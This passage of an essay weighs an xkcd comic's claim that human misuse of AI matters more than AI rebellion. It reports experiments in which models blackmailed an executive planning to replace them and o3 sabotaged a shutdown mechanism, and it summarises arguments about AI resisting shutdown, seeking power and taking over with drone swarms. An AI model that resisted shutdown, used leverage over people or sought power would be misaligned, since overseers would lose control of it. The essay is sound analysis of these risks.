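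Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, so the case is less about who commands the military than about what the government may do to a company that refuses. Because the Pentagon can switch suppliers, one company is also a weak check on it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. The last section described how obedient machines could spare a ruler the need for people who might refuse. A supplier could refuse in their place, but only until the ruler found a more willing one.

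A limit of "all lawful uses" rules out only what the law prohibits. If Anthropic is right that the law has fallen behind, the phrase permits a great deal of surveillance that legislators never considered. The democratic argument is therefore a better case for having legislators write the limits than for leaving them to a defence secretary. It is not a good case for leaving them to Amodei either, since a company that decides what an army may do also has considerable power.

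### Obedient to whom?

At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's lawyer focused more on trust and the prospect that Anthropic would draw new red lines, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

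If Claude refuses a customer's order because Anthropic trained it to, Anthropic is using its power over the customer. If Claude does something that neither Anthropic nor the customer wanted, nobody is using it to gain power, and that is a different problem, closer to misalignment.

We learn little about Munroe's third tick from either problem. A missile that picks the wrong target shows that its makers' control is imperfect, and a refusal shows that a machine can obey one party while refusing another. Even a good record with today's weapons would not settle whether a much more capable system would turn against everyone it is meant to obey.

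## What do alignment researchers answer?

Alignment researchers and writers who share their fears mostly agree that people will misuse AI. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, a short answer on LessWrong, compares AI with fire, which can cook food or burn down a village. But a fire lit with good intentions can also spread, and nobody yet knows how to give a highly capable system safe goals. Some replies that build on this point address the comic itself, and others address similar arguments.

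### Does a machine have to wake up?

In Munroe's timeline, AI becomes self-aware and then rebels. Alignment researchers disagree with the comic itself on this point, because they think AI could rebel without becoming self-aware.

In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote a Washington Post article against worrying about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the blogger Scott Alexander criticised it. One of Alexander's readers objected that today's specialised programs would never lead to superintelligence, because nothing in an algorithm becomes self-aware. Alexander replied, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, that he had no idea what self-awareness was, but that computers without it could already beat people at chess, Go and StarCraft. He cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who likened asking whether a computer can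 think to asking whether a submarine can swim. Alexander added that the submarine could "just nuke you anyway", even if a critic proved from the blueprints that nothing in its engine swims.

*The Problem*, published by MIRI, the research institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that a dangerous machine would need to pursue a goal persistently but would not need feelings. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about its opponent, but it plans ahead, changes tactics when blocked and keeps trying to win. A system that pursued a goal like this in the physical world would treat people as obstacles whenever they interfered. It would also try to stop anyone from switching it off, since it could hardly reach its goal afterwards. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so such a system would probably seek them whatever its goal was. Researchers call this tendency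 *instrumental convergence*.

The philosopher Michael Huemer is not persuaded, though in Fake Nous' *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* he accepts that software without a mind can kill. His example is Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber killed in March 2018, the month of the comic, as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software detected her six seconds before the collision but recognised her as a person too late. The car failed to brake, but it did not swerve after her. Killing every human would take a long plan that countered everything people might try, and Huemer thinks a program is very unlikely to produce one by mistake. He thinks the usual extinction stories work only if the AI literally has desires, as we do. A later blog post, Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), also questions whether we should reason about AI as if it had preferences.

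Huemer is right about accidents. But checkmates are a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves in chess, and Stockfish finds them neither by accident nor out of desire in his sense. A commenter on his post makes nearly the same point, that he has confused being conscious with taking steps towards an objective. His argument leaves open whether training will ever produce a system with a dangerous objective, which is more worth debating than whether the system will have feelings.

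Munroe could answer by changing only his label, to "AI pursues goals that nobody gave it". Human misuse would still come first, and he could still worry about the people who own the swarms. He would lose a useful warning sign, though, because we might notice a machine becoming self-aware but could easily miss one that had been pursuing a slightly wrong goal all along.

### Who makes the machines obey?

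In the title text, Munroe worries about whom the machines give power to. This assumes that the machines follow orders, which requires somebody to align them first. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) work out what this implies for AGI in a strong sense, meaning AI that is better than people at virtually every intellectual task and able to overpower humanity.

If such a system is misaligned, it may well take over, because power would help it achieve almost any goal. If it is aligned with a small group, the group can use it to subjugate everyone else. A would-be dictator needs a system that will carry out a plan with many steps, and he cannot rely on one that has its own plans. Better alignment may therefore make an AI takeover less likely and a human takeover more likely.

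The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the danger of misuse follows from the definition of alignment, because a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, arguing that it depends on whom the system is aligned with. A system aligned with one general leaves everyone else exposed, but a system aligned with every being whose interests matter morally would ignore none of them, so the definition would no longer imply misuse.

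Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to take over but still too unreliable for a dictator to use. Or it might pose both dangers, being obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order but still liable to take over later. A system whose goals happen to match its operator's today is also less useful to him than one that changes its goals whenever he changes his mind.

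Some misaligned systems may not be very dangerous. A machine with the goal "have fun tonight" has much less reason to seize power than one with the goal "maximize pleasure", which has no limit in time or space. A machine that acts on habit, without planning, may also be less likely to seek power, although Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that training could reward power-seeking habits too.

They call the problem a tradeoff rather than a strict dilemma because there are ways out in principle. How severe the tradeoff is depends on the methods researchers actually use, and what we know about those is not encouraging. Companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, or on ratings that another model gives by following written principles. The inventors of the second method, called constitutional AI, acknowledged that it could make "pernicious systems" easier to train. A third method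 adjusts the representations inside a model to make it more honest, and anyone who can do that can also make it less honest.

A small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals. So even if a company aligned its system with all of humanity, anyone with enough access could retrain it to serve their own goals. The company's designers already have that access, and a government could coerce them into using it.

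Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cover only a few techniques and call the matter "necessarily speculative". They don't want to give up on alignment, because a large fall in the risk of AI rebellion could be worth a small rise in the risk of human misuse. They put more hope in measures that should reduce both risks, such as slowing the race between companies and having outsiders assess a system before its release.

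All of this bears more on people who want to postpone alignment than on the comic, and Munroe's side can take much of it as support. If alignment succeeds, the people who own the machines become more dangerous. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, goes further, arguing that the fundamental danger is the power of superintelligence, whether or not it goes rogue, and that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. A killer drone also needs very little alignment, because its software has to find and hit a target, not learn what a ruler wants for his country. The tradeoff would matter for software that ran the ruler's ministries or planned his wars, but much less for the first drone swarms.

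### Does sooner mean more urgent?

Munroe only states his own worry in the comic, and people who argue that misuse deserves attention first have gone further. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Alexander's main complaint was that Acemoglu reasoned "AI Is Dangerous Now, So It Can't Be Dangerous Later". Alexander compared this to dismissing fears of famine in 2100 because climate change is already contributing to wildfires.

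Suppose one hazard is 5 years away and takes 2 years to prepare for, while another is 12 years away and takes 15 years to prepare for. We could wait three years before preparing for the first, but we should have started on the second three years ago.

As a second illustration, suppose that the stage of human misuse and the stage of AI rebellion each carry a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Since we reach the rebellion only if we survive the misuse, the chance that rebellion wipes us out is 0.9 × 10%, or 9%, which is only one percentage point lower than if it came first. Halving the chance to 5% would require a 50% chance that misuse wiped us out first.

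The arithmetic is correct, but the first illustration works only if somebody knows what to do with the 15 years. One of Alexander's readers imagined an engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who correctly predicts that explosives will one day destroy whole cities, and who wants a Gunpowder Safety Committee. The committee could have done nothing useful about nuclear weapons, because nobody yet knew what an isotope was, and would have done better to think about Ottoman cannon and the city walls. Another reader wanted present harms dealt with first, and promised to worry about fifty-foot dogs "after you get this normal dog's teeth out of my backside". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that the unknowns grow so quickly the further ahead one looks that planning around far-off forecasts becomes "impractical".

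Alexander offered his own comparison, to programmers in 1970 who couldn't have predicted the computers of 2000 but could have seen that storing a year as two digits would eventually cause trouble. He admitted that people mostly get out of these comparisons whatever answer they put in. The gunpowder story was probably a better objection in 2021 than it is now, because the engineer had no uranium to experiment on, while researchers can now look for early forms of misbehaviour in models that anyone can use. But researchers still can't be sure that what they learn will apply to much more capable systems.

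The comic's argument is stronger when it is about public attention, which is limited. Someone who thinks autonomous weapons are the bigger danger can reasonably want people to hear about them first. Alexander agrees in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* that this argument "potentially makes sense". But this is an argument about news coverage, and newspapers can put drones first without stopping laboratories from working on alignment.

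### How long is the gap?

Dealing with misuse first and rebellion afterwards requires a long gap between the two. In *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), Alexander wrote that if AI improves slowly, we'll have to worry about who controls it, but if it suddenly surpasses us, which researchers call a *hard takeoff*, there may be no time to get it under anyone's control.

The philosopher William MacAskill expects something between the two. In the discussion around *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one year. At that rate, a two-year gap would shrink to between five and eight months. He also gives a 10% to 20% probability to much larger accelerations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI takeover, human takeover and drone swarms together as challenges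 that such an acceleration could bring.

AI rebellion could also come first. Armies buy equipment slowly, whereas a general-purpose model can improve in a data centre without a defence contract. A model might therefore become able to act against its owners before any army has an unstoppable robot swarm.

Models already act against their operators' wishes in tests. In an experiment published in June 2025, Anthropic put sixteen models from several developers to work inside fictional companies. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

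In another 2025 experiment, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that a shutdown was coming. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, as CryptoSlate's *‘People deserve to know this threat is coming’* reports. It did so in 7 of 100 runs with that instruction and in 79 of 100 without it.

An obvious objection is that the scenarios are contrived. An office worker is unlikely to learn of both their own replacement and their boss's affair from the same inbox, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately left the models few other options. It also said that it had seen no such behaviour in real use. A model trained on a lot of fiction may just be continuing the story. The shutdown figures also suggest that conflicting instructions may explain some of the behaviour, since o3 mostly complied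 when told that the shutdown took priority over the maths.

Contrivance can't explain everything, because 7 runs in 100 is still too many for a machine to disobey a direct order. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested. If it was only playing along with an obvious story, we would expect the reverse. But the comparison relies on what the model wrote about its situation, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung caution that a model's written reasoning may not accurately represent what goes on inside it.

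A contrived office scenario is far from a rebellion against human control, which supports the comic's view. Conduction's *This is going to hurt part 5 the singularity*, a company blog post, describes a gym-booking agent that cancelled a stranger's reservation because it was obeying its user, and argues that such obedience is the real danger. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives a reason to expect a long gap before any rebellion. It distinguishes new AI methods from the products built with them and from the adoption of those products, and expects the large economic and social effects to take decades, with people and organisations mostly in control. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform every office next year, but it is less reassuring about a system that could do serious harm from inside the company that built it, before anyone else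 had adopted it.

### Who would end up with the swarms?

Holden Karnofsky, in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, asks what would happen if AI systems attacked us, leaving aside whether they would want to. He estimates that whoever trains the first AI with roughly human abilities could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces and reserves. The copies would need a place where humans couldn't switch them off. He thinks they could defend a piece of territory fairly easily if AI systems were already operating large numbers of drones and other military equipment.

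This directly challenges the comic, because Munroe draws the swarms and the rebellion as separate worries, and the swarms could make the rebellion succeed. It also weakens one of Huemer's more comforting arguments. He compares a hostile superintelligence to a genius in a prison cell, or to a chess program that starts without a knight, and expects humans to keep enough of an advantage to win. An army that puts an AI in charge of its drones removes the AI's initial disadvantage.

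Munroe could reply that this is one more reason to worry about the swarms, since keeping AI out of weapons would make both a human takeover and an AI takeover harder. That is probably his side's best answer to any of the five replies, but it is incomplete. Karnofsky doesn't think the AI systems would need ready-made weapons, because they could earn money, recruit human allies and have equipment built for them.

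Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, reject the question of who gets the power. Their book argues that by default we lose control of a superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). MIRI writes of artificial superintelligence (ASI) that "you don't thereby 'have' an ASI; rather, the ASI has you". On this view, it makes no difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it. In a 2015 essay reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, Alexander proposes that if Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligence, we should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would at least be controlling it.

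If they are right, Munroe's title text stops being true at some level of capability, because the machines no longer give anyone power. The claim depends on alignment being extremely hard. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Kraus (2025) reviews the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and finds such confidence premature. He points out that engineers, unlike evolution, can stop and test what they are making, and that AI systems might help to align their successors. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method that works on systems too weak to kill us may fail on the first one that can. Kraus doubts that the divide between weak and dangerous systems will be so sharp.

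He also complains that the book leaves open what happens before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Its central story follows Sable, a fictional AI that starts out able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and goes on to take over the world. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out. Kraus thinks job losses, deepfake scams or autonomous weapons would probably have alarmed people long before then, and that people might have acted.

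Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not concerned about any AI that exists today, so someone could accept their whole argument and still share Munroe's worry. If they are right, a ruler who built a superintelligence would die with everyone else, but he might have used swarms of robots to rule for years before that.
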